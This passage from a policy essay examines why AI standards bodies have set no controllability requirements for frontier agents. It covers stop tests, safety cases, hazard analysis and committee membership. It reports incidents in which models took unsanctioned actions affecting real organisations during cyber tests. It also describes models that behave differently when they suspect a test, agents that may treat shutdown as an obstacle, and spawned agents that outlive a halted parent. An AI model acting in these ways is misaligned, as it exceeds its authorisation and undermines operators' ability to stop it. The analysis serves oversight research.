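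These cases suggest that a test can be informative even when the model recognises it. A model that is reckless whenever it believes it is in a simulation will also be reckless in real use whenever it mistakenly believes this. Such mistakes may not be rare. In the OpenAI study, models mentioned being in a test in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real-use cases. A full account of an agent's reliability would need its failure rates when it suspects a test and when it does not, and how often it suspects one in real use.

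Those rates cannot be calculated from the incidents. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that also turned out to have internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. Dividing four by 481 million gives a nearly meaningless rate, because the search was deliberately broad and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which the model could have broken into a real system.

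A smaller set of runs from AISI has a clearer denominator. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge 43 times, with internet access deliberately enabled and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of those runs. That is 21 per cent, with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. The rate is alarming for this challenge, but it does not predict how often the model would exceed its instructions on another task, such as moving a company's customer records.

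The incidents show that a frontier model can exceed its instructions in ways its testers did not plan for, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four cases independently, which may help establish what the models believed at the time.

### Benchmarks and open problems

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed the benchmarks available for each of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess. It calls evaluation of cybersecurity risk "quite mature" but says that evaluation of loss of control is in its early stages.

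Its only example of a measurement for loss of control is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with 50 per cent reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has a definition, a method and a unit, so it is closer to measurement consensus than most of the alternatives. However, it measures capability and does not show whether an agent can be controlled. An agent that can work alone for eight hours has more opportunity to escape control than one that can work alone for ten minutes, but either may stop when told to.

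Vanschoren wants benchmarks for propensity as well, because a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. Every general-purpose model would first get a fairly cheap screening that checked for signs of loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold or were meant for high-risk uses would face the expensive tests. The study also recommends standard procedures for running benchmarks and safeguards against developers gaming them. Many existing safety benchmarks cover only narrow subjects, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

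The study also suggests that the authorities update safety benchmarks about every six months, because models soon become too capable for the existing ones. Frequent updates would make it harder to compare results over time. If an agent fails 2 per cent of the January trials and its successor fails 3 per cent of the July trials, the successor may be worse or the July trials may be harder. Testers would have to run both agents on both versions to tell which.

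Since that study, testers have produced much more data on propensity, including the cheating rates and AISI's sabotage test, but better data will not resolve every problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unresolved problems by cause. Some persist because there is no scientific or technical consensus, others because frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, and the rest because organisations carry out agreed measures badly or not at all. The paper proposes no solutions, and it warns that a subject may have few listed problems only because researchers do not yet understand it well enough to describe its problems.

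There seems to be no scientific consensus on how evaluation awareness affects a stop test. OpenAI's results and Anthropic's experiment with Sonnet 4.5 point in opposite directions, and there is no agreed method for correcting a failure rate to account for either effect. Resolving this will take more experiments, and a committee could not do it by choosing better wording.

Conflict with established risk management begins earlier, at the planning stage. Ziosi and colleagues describe planning as starting from a product's intended use, and JTC 21's drafts start there too. This affects measurement because estimating how often an agent would ignore a stop command in use requires a list of situations and some idea of how common each one is. A forklift manufacturer can draw up that list from a few months of warehouse records. The developer of a general-purpose agent cannot do so before release, because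 customers have yet to invent many of its uses, so even perfectly conducted trials would sample from the wrong population.

Poor implementation is easier to fix. Ziosi and colleagues mention that developers publish documentation of their models' intended uses and limits unevenly, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Reports of test results have similar gaps, which developers could close without new science. A developer that announces a 1 per cent failure rate could also publish the number of runs, the number of separate scenarios, how it counted refusals, and how often the model mentioned a test. Cheema's request belongs partly in this category. Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests in 2025 and compared the results, so it could try the same with newer models and publish how much their behaviour changed. It would also have to check that the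 suppression had not altered the models in other ways.

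## Whether immature measurement rules out a standard

The usual explanation for the missing requirement is that nobody can yet measure control well enough to write one. Set out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A standard records consensus on methods.
2. A controllability requirement needs a valid test of controllability.
3. No such test has consensus behind it.
4. So nobody can yet write a standard for controllability.

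The third premise has the most evidence behind it, including the unresolved effect of evaluation awareness on stop tests. Developers concede the general point. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety group, calls the science of measuring AI safety "relatively immature".

Analysts can't avoid this problem by estimating the risk indirectly. For cyberattacks, they can split an attack into steps, give each step a probability and combine them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that this method fails for loss of control because there is no established way to divide the process into steps, no catastrophe has yet happened to provide a base rate, and tests of models' tendencies are too immature to provide the probabilities.

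Bisconti and Galisai give the best defence of the first premise. They write that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. Without such methods, a developer could try different laboratories until one passed its agent. In its standardisation request on AI, the Commission likewise held that the state of the art does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage", as quoted by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Most tests of whether an agent will stop are still experimental.

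A committee can agree on how to build a shutdown mechanism, or what to record about one, even if its members disagree about how to measure the result. Some developers already agree on certain practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove insufficient.

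The second premise therefore matters most. Its defenders can point to good requirements in other fields. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes a European specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts carry them out, what the testers must record and the results a product must achieve. A defender could argue that anything looser would let a developer pass an audit with an agent that ignores its operator, much as a factory can pass an audit while making mediocre brakes.

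Immature measurement is a good reason to want a valid test, but it doesn't show that every requirement needs one. Safety engineers have often had to write standards for properties they could not measure directly.

### IEC 61508 and prescribed methods

IEC 61508 is the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, such as the circuit that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four "safety integrity levels", and the level a safety function needs depends on how dangerous its failure would be. For a function that operates rarely, the top level corresponds to fewer than one failure in every 10,000 times the function is needed.

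Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a sensor will fail from records of how such parts wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its design or code, and showing by testing alone that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. IEC 61508 therefore lists development methods for software and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each safety integrity level. For example, it recommends mathematical proof of a program's properties more strongly at the top level than at the lower ones. A developer that leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify the omission.

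This is a counterexample to the second premise, if the premise covers every kind of requirement. An assessor checks that the developer used the methods competently, without measuring the software's failure rate. Critics object that little evidence links any particular set of methods to a particular failure rate, so the level assigned to a piece of software may suggest more precision than anyone can justify. But engineers have used the methods for decades and can explain why each should catch certain mistakes.

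Frontier models lack a comparable list. A committee could write "highly recommended" beside a training technique, but it could not say how much that technique reduces the chance that an agent ignores a stop command after ten hours of work. Pouget and Zuhdi also note that engineers can break conventional software into simple components and check them separately, then in combination. They compare machine learning systems to the human body, which nobody designed part by part. They say the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems for this reason.

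The approach applies much better to the equipment around a model. A gateway that cuts an agent's network access, or a program that cancels all its credentials, can be ordinary software. Engineers could build either using the methods in IEC 61508, even if no one understood the model.

They would still have to choose an integrity level, which normally requires knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, but any particular agent has a definite set of permissions, and a standard could base the level on those. An agent that can only read documents might need the lowest level, and one that can rent servers and spend money might need a high one, whatever task the customer intended.

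A bigger difficulty is that IEC 61508 deals mainly with accidental faults. Unlike a pressure valve, an AI agent might look for a way around its shutdown circuit, and NIST and its partner agencies advise developers to expect this. The standard's methods would have to be combined with security testing in which people or other models try to get past that circuit.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard has long lists of hazards and topics, and the manufacturer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then looks for gaps. The manufacturer chooses its own tests, and the standard sets no maximum crash rate. Once the vehicle is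 on the road, the manufacturer must track indicators that would show if an assumption in the argument was wrong.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, lists UL 4600 among existing safety standards. It also helps explain why a safety argument may be necessary. Testing is widely used but gives no formal guarantees. Formal verification gives them but scales poorly to large systems. Monitoring a system in operation is difficult because there is often no correct answer to compare its output with. A safety case can combine all three methods so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses.

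For the agent that moves customer records, the main claim might be that the operator can halt it before it does serious harm. Four smaller claims would support this:

- The agent can act on the outside world only through one gateway.
- The gateway closes within ten seconds of a command.
- The agent cannot get round the gateway or obtain another way out.
- Someone, or some automatic monitor, will notice trouble early enough to give the command.

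The developer could support the first claim with a network diagram and an inspection, and the second with a few thousand trials of the gateway, which behaves the same way whether or not a model detects that it is being tested. The third depends on what the model can do, and the best evidence would be a report from people who had tried to get the model to escape. The fourth is uncertain because monitors miss things. An assessor would know which claims to question, and could reject the case if the only evidence for the third was a weekend of testing.

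Safety cases have a poor record when the people preparing them assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A frontier developer with a release date also has an incentive to assume its system is safe, and few outside assessors know enough to challenge that assumption.

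Bisconti and Galisai nevertheless think safety cases, which they call assurance cases, suit AI because nobody can explain the inner workings of most models well enough to prove the models safe. They think a standard should supply a template and a shared vocabulary so that an assessor can follow the argument and dispute it. They add that developing the template would take time and trials on many products.

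A car's safety case applies to certain roads, speeds and weather. For an agent, the equivalent limits would be its tools, its permissions and how long it may run. A customer who connected the agent to a new payment service would be outside those limits and would need a new safety argument. Such limits can be written down, although they are inconvenient for a product marketed on the promise that customers can connect it to anything.

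### Hazard analysis without probabilities

A standard could require developers to look for hazards using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) or a similar method. In STPA, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information flows back to each controller. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks how it could cause harm. The controller might fail to give it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each of these failures.

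Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a hypothetical frontier developer, using public documents from real ones. One harmful command they found was an order to kill an instance of the agent, given after it had already done damage. They identified two possible causes: staff might see the problem but lose time getting a decision, or the warning might reach them late. The second is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends. With such monitoring, a stop command can arrive too late even if the agent always obeys instantly.

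Testing the model would not reveal this problem. Fixing it requires changing the organisation, and a standard can require that change without any measure of the model's obedience.

The same researchers used a related method to look for gaps in developers' published safety frameworks, and found about 50 points to question. Some concerned speed, such as a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent issuing a thousand commands a second would issue 1.8 million. Others concerned who was responsible. The published material described the authority to pause or restrict an agent but didn't say who held it, and it named someone who could expand an agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may well have such people. A standard could require a developer to name them, and an assessor could check this in an afternoon.

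A third method, which looks at how ordinary work wears safeguards down, revealed a risk that when a developer replaces a model, the agent's abilities can change overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old model. That suggests another simple requirement, to retest the monitors and the shutdown mechanism before each new model starts work.

Different analysts using these methods would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, so two assessors could disagree about whether an analysis was complete. Carlucci and colleagues lacked the data to rank their hazards by likelihood or severity, and their use of language models to generate candidate scenarios may have skewed the list. The method for studying gradual wear assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, but an agent might.

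But the lack of a fixed purpose matters less here than in most safety work, because Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the developer's own organisation, where somebody knows which systems the agent can reach. They also suggest some measures that need no new science, including the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules.

### What independent drafters have written

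Several groups outside the three main standards bodies have already tried to write text for general-purpose or frontier AI. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's framework for developers of large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Gipiškis and colleagues, most of them from the AI Standards Lab, catalogued risks and safety measures and put the text in the public domain so that committees could copy it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers test for dangerous abilities. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author of the insurance report by Trout and colleagues. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises its requirements.

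| Draft | What it specifies about control | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Keep a means of deactivating the model, and track serious risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Each developer sets its own limits |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Describes possible measures, such as restricting web access during training, but not when to use them | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Describes tests of dangerous abilities, including some kinds of autonomous behaviour | None, as it describes current practice |
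| AIUC-1 | Outside experts test at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or exceeds its scope | None in CompliancePoint's summary |

None of these drafters appears to have set a passing threshold for control, although they had no national delegations to satisfy and no Commission request to follow. This supports the third premise. If a good threshold were available and only procedure prevented its adoption, at least one private group would probably have published it.

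Gipiškis and colleagues offer a further reason for the gap, which is that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgment. In a mature field, engineers can look up a threshold that lawmakers have already approved, but they can't yet do this for general-purpose AI. Their catalogue also treats the sources of risk as established, while marking some of the safety measures "experimental". There seems to be more agreement about what can go wrong than about which measures work.

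AIUC-1 comes closest to a performance standard, because it requires repeated tests of what agents do. LatticeFlow AI's catalogue page *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in six areas for the January 2026 version. The catalogue can link controls to pass-or-fail evaluations, but so far it links none to AIUC-1. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality site, warns that one small company drives the standard commercially. Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurance to cover loss of control. They suggest special institutions instead, such as a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, with government support.

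The Berkeley centre published a second profile, for AI agents, in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile responds to systems that make decisions and pursue goals on their own. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) makes two objections to the profile's guidance on shutdown. First, the guidance treats an agent as a single thing, although the agent may have given tasks and passwords to other agents: "Killing the parent does not recall the children." Second, an agent pursuing a goal may treat shutdown as an obstacle and work around it.

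Drafters could answer the first objection today by requiring separate credentials for every agent that another agent starts, as with the 40 copies, and a stop command that cancels them all. The second objection is harder to answer because it depends on how the model behaves when it has a reason to resist, which nobody can measure reliably.

### The danger of standardising too early

Suppose JTC 21 had a mandate for frontier models and adopted a stop test next year. The test interrupts an agent ten minutes into each of 300 office tasks and requires it to halt every time. Suppose also that the Commission cites the standard, and developers add thousands of interruptions at the ten-minute mark to their training, so every agent soon passes. An agent that ignores its operator ten hours into a task would pass too, and the authorities would have to presume that its developer had met the legal requirement.

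Without the standard, the same developer would have had to defend its choice of test, so the weak standard would leave the authorities worse off than no standard at all. It would also discourage research, since a developer gains little by paying for a harder test than the law recognises. And companies that had built their compliance around the old test would have a reason to oppose a new one.

Temporary arrangements can also become permanent. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable but worries that the improvised methods of a secret US review process will "harden into the permanent structure" of US policy. She proposes that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has long done for encryption, where export rules specify key lengths in bits.

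A trigger of this kind is easier to justify than a pass mark. Key length only determines which products need a closer look; it doesn't measure how much harm they will do. A control standard could similarly impose its strictest duties on agents that can work unattended for more than a certain number of hours, without setting a rate at which those agents must obey. Testers can measure how long an agent can work unattended fairly well.

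Some people in industry and government want to try tests out before they become binding. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Passing would become compulsory only once the assessment had proved "effective and robust" (quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says it wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

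This plan's weakness is that it sets no time limit on the voluntary stage. Developers could always argue, often correctly, that the tests weren't robust yet.

### The cost of waiting

On 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month, mentions the incident among a series of escapes from test environments. Engineers could have tested the switch in advance without a theory of the model's intentions. A requirement to test it regularly might have revealed the fault, depending on its cause.

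In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. If that continues, a standards body that waits for measurement to catch up may see the gap widen each year.

AI is often compared to aviation. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* recalls that flying was dangerous in the 1920s and became safe over decades as regulators and engineers learned from accidents. The column also notes that if people permanently lost control of a powerful model, they might have no chance to learn from it. Most failures to stop an agent will be far less serious, and developers can learn from those if somebody records and shares them. This is an argument for standardising incident reports before anything else.

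Waiting also leaves the work to others. Australia announced in November that it would legislate duties for frontier developers, including independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet specified which models the law will cover. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors without government oversight. They hope to start it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). If they succeed, their own tests could become the accepted ones before SC 42 or JTC 21 has a draft.

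Acting early is dangerous mostly when a standard sets a pass mark, because a weak one can mislead the authorities for years. The main drawback of waiting is that it delays requirements such as monthly kill switch tests, which are unlikely to do much harm even if they later prove insufficient. They could still give false comfort if a developer advertised its certificate as proof that its model was under control, so the standard would have to state plainly what the certificate covers.

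### What committees could write now

Immature measurement does rule out one kind of standard, a performance requirement that sets a threshold for the model's own behaviour. For example, no committee could responsibly require a frontier agent to obey at least 99.9 per cent of stop commands in ordinary use, because no laboratory could verify compliance and the figure would have no dependable meaning.

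It does not succeed against requirements that an assessor can check without knowing how the model will behave. At least four kinds are possible with present knowledge:

- **Documentation.** Before an agent starts work, the developer lists every account, server and permission it can use, and names a person who can withdraw each one.
- **Stop mechanisms.** The developer can cut off the agent, and any agents it has started, from outside. It tests this at fixed intervals and before every change of model, and reports how long it took. Agents also halt automatically if their monitor fails, a case for which the US agencies' October practices already recommend a shutdown policy, according to The Vanguard USA.
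- **Reporting.** The developer records every failure to stop and every near miss in a common format. Bisconti and Galisai suggest logging which tools an agent used, with what settings and results, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.
- **Safety arguments.** The developer explains in writing why it believes people can stop the agent in time, and an independent assessor tries to find the flaws. Where the evidence is too thin to set a threshold, the developer releases the agent in stages and widens access only if monitoring finds no sign of trouble, as Bisconti and Galisai also propose.

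The second item could include a number, such as a requirement that a gateway close within ten seconds. Two laboratories testing this should get much the same result. This would be a performance requirement, but it would cover only the barrier, not the behaviour of an agent that had found a way round it. A committee could also require developers to publish their results on the best available stop tests without setting a pass mark. After a few years, those results would help identify which tests predict what agents do in use.

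Immature measurement therefore explains why no standards body has set how often frontier models must obey, but not why none has issued binding requirements of these four kinds for these models.

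## Committee membership, procedure and pace

Immature measurement only partly explains why standards lack controllability requirements. Critics of AI standardisation tend to blame the committees, saying the work is too slow, the procedure does not suit the subject, and large technology companies have too much influence. Good evidence supports parts of all three complaints, but little of it concerns controllability.

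### How long TS 8200 took

The ISO/IEC specification on controllability, TS 8200, took 32 months from pre-draft to publication, according to its listed dates. The project entered the pre-draft stage on 11 August 2021, reached the draft stage on 29 October 2023 and was published on 10 April 2024. In 2026 Anthropic alone went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, a new model every two or three months. At that rate, a company would release about a dozen models in the time TS 8200 took.

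The committee finished TS 8200 four months before the ISO/IEC due date of 11 August 2024. About 26 of the project's 32 months passed before the draft stage, which suggests that writing the text took much longer than approving it.

The comparison with model releases is also a little unfair, since a rule that developers must test their kill switches does not go out of date when a new model appears. The problem with TS 8200 is that its subject never changed. The original proposal, preserved on BSI's comment page *Information technology -- Artificial intelligence -- Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, has almost the same scope as the published document. The specification's four areas stayed the same even though ChatGPT came out during the project. A committee working twice as fast would probably have published much the same text at the end of 2022.

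SC 42 has been slow to take up new technology in other documents too. Its amendment adding generative AI to its vocabulary passed a ballot in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, with comments still to resolve. Amendments on agentic AI were then only a "new project to come", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). These dates suggest that SC 42 started thinking about agents late, although the missing vocabulary need not delay a stop requirement, because a committee can define terms inside a single standard.

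### The attempt to speed up JTC 21

JTC 21 has had more trouble meeting deadlines. Its first finished standard, EN 18286, became applicable about 41 months after the Commission's first request. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025. The public enquiry, revision, approval and Commission review then took exactly a year.

People involved disagree about the cause of the delays. According to ETUC, Commission officials told JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts more weight on a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that large US technology companies had pushed to use that standard for quality management. The dispute delayed the work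 by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected companies of delaying on purpose to keep the work at the international level, but the investigation gives no direct evidence of this. The companies lost the dispute when the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, hoping to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If a draft received a positive vote at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second vote.

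Several of the experts leading the standards projects objected within days. In a letter summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' own rules and the principles of standardisation. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that every draft would still go to public enquiry. JTC 21's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

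When CEN and CENELEC skip the second vote, anyone who wants a stricter text has to wait, because JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. For example, a request during the 2026 enquiry for a test of the stop function in the human oversight standard would have to wait for a revision if JTC 21 used this shortcut.

The measures have not saved as much time as CEN and CENELEC hoped. In late 2025, JTC 21 expected to send its text on human oversight to enquiry on 23 January 2026 and to finish its draft on risk management by mid-December. In Germany, the enquiries on the two texts began in August and September 2026. By early December 2026, the Commission had cited a standard for only one of the ten areas in its request.

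On 30 September 2025 the technical board stopped registering new JTC 21 projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. This decision was less noticed but matters more for frontier AI. A working group has to deal with the enquiry comments on its mandated standards before starting anything else. Anyone who has proposed a standard on controlling frontier models since then has probably had to wait, and may still be waiting.

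But the freeze accounts for only the past 14 months. Before it, JTC 21 had taken up several subjects outside the ten requested areas, including the environmental impact of AI and the qualifications of professional AI ethicists. The project lists ETUC published in late 2025 include nothing on controlling frontier models. Members could have proposed the subject earlier, but apparently no proposal succeeded.

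### Postponed duties

The EU delayed the legal duties for high-risk AI systems because the standards were late. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the duties depend on whether standards and other support were ready. The resulting regulation, which took effect in July 2026, set later dates instead. According to a legal update from Mondaq (2026), the postponement is meant to allow time for standards and support measures, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as toys and medical devices.

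A company that dislikes the duties therefore has a reason to welcome late standards, but this does not show that any company caused the delay. The delay at JTC 21 has not postponed anyone's duty to assess loss of control, because the Code of Practice covers frontier models in the absence of standards.

### How experts reach the committees

National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, nominate most of the experts in SC 42 and JTC 21. Each national body runs a "mirror committee" that decides how the country will vote. The experts write drafts in working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers, and the national delegations vote on the drafts.

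To take part, organisations usually pay a membership fee to the national standards body, and experts or their employers cover travel and hotels. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of meetings where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to disclose which clients they represent.

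The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can take part in the discussions but have no vote. According to the European Commission, the consumer body ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union body ETUC receives €366,000 for their standards work across all subjects. Some of them hold influential posts. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

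Money also affects how people work once they have joined a committee. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), is based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts. It found that large companies tend to send teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and funding to take part. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write the text.

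### Who the members are

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people who were named in others' posts or whose conference profiles mentioned the committee. They found 143 people and compared them with the published membership lists of national committees.

| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
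|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found online) | 55 per cent, including consultancies | 16 per cent, including think tanks | 9 per cent |
| French mirror committee | More than half | 18 per cent | 4 per cent |
| British mirror committee | More than half | About 20 per cent | 2 of 89 members |
| Dutch mirror committee | 30 of 52 members | No figure | No figure |

The JTC 21 figures depend on what people disclose about themselves online. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias, but a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from advertising a seat on the committee than a civil servant does. The sample was also incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at over 300.

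The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry made up the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later, the Commission cited a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups and reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

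The two counts may be closer than they seem. Of the 143 people found online, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. If the survey counted most consultants as independents, doing the same for the online sample would lower the companies' share to 38 per cent. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how the survey classified people or how many answered.

Even less is known about who takes part in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory found no figures on ISO participation more recent than a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The expert who sits on both committees said that lobbying often limited ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, because "requirements cost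 industry a lot of money". This is one anonymous person's account, but it fits the many SC 42 documents that offer only guidance.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

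The Commission answered that those rules would keep AI providers off the committee, because members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This is a fair objection to copying all of the rules, but not to publishing affiliations. In a separate statement to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule against releasing working documents and said that a public website and newsletter went beyond customary practice. They gave no membership figures.

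The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her office's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had subjected their standards to meaningful review, but she suggested ways it could encourage more openness. Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

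### Frontier developers and safety researchers

Some companies that build frontier models take part. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, and found Meta on the British mirror committee. It does not mention anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it named only some of the people it found. A company's presence is also weak evidence of expertise, since a standards specialist at Google may never have tested whether an agent stops on command.

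There is less evidence about safety researchers' participation. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, was among about 200 registered participants at the November 2025 plenary, which it attended as part of a national delegation. Others may take part without saying so publicly. At least one working group, the one on engineering, would welcome more help. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, its leader, Davenport, asks readers to have their national body nominate them.

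### Whether a different committee would have set a requirement

The drafting of the Code of Practice is the closest thing to a test of whether membership and pace explain the gap. Independent experts, including safety researchers, wrote it in nine months. It is stricter on loss of control than anything from SC 42, but it still does not specify how often a model must obey. Corporate Europe Observatory would object that the drafters were not free from industry influence, because model providers had their own workshops with the experts in charge. But the companies did not remove a required rate of obedience, because the Code's earlier drafts contained none.

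ISO also tried changing committee membership for ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility. It set up six stakeholder groups and departed from its usual procedure for adopting standards (ETUC, 2024). The work lasted from 2003 to 2010 and produced guidance rather than requirements. Social responsibility may be even harder to measure than control, so the case is limited evidence, but it shows that a more balanced committee can be slow and still avoid firm rules.

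Broader membership might even make agreement harder. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, suggests a similar problem with bias in AI, where consensus among people with diverging interests may be impossible while the state of the art is unsettled. Another explanation for vague standards, from Gornet, is that the standards bodies avoid difficult value judgments. Choosing how often an agent may ignore its operator is such a judgment, and safety researchers would have to make it too.

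Different members could have had more influence on requirements that need no such figure, such as regular tests of shutdown mechanisms. These requirements cost developers money, and a committee with fewer developers and more safety researchers would probably have been readier to adopt them. Such a committee might also have been more likely to raise the subject at all. For JTC 21, the lack of people who would propose such a project may matter as much as the number of company employees who might oppose it.

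Nobody outside the committees can tell whether a member of SC 42 or JTC 21 has ever proposed a limit on stopping time and had it rejected. JTC 21's minutes might record such a proposal, but only participants can read them.
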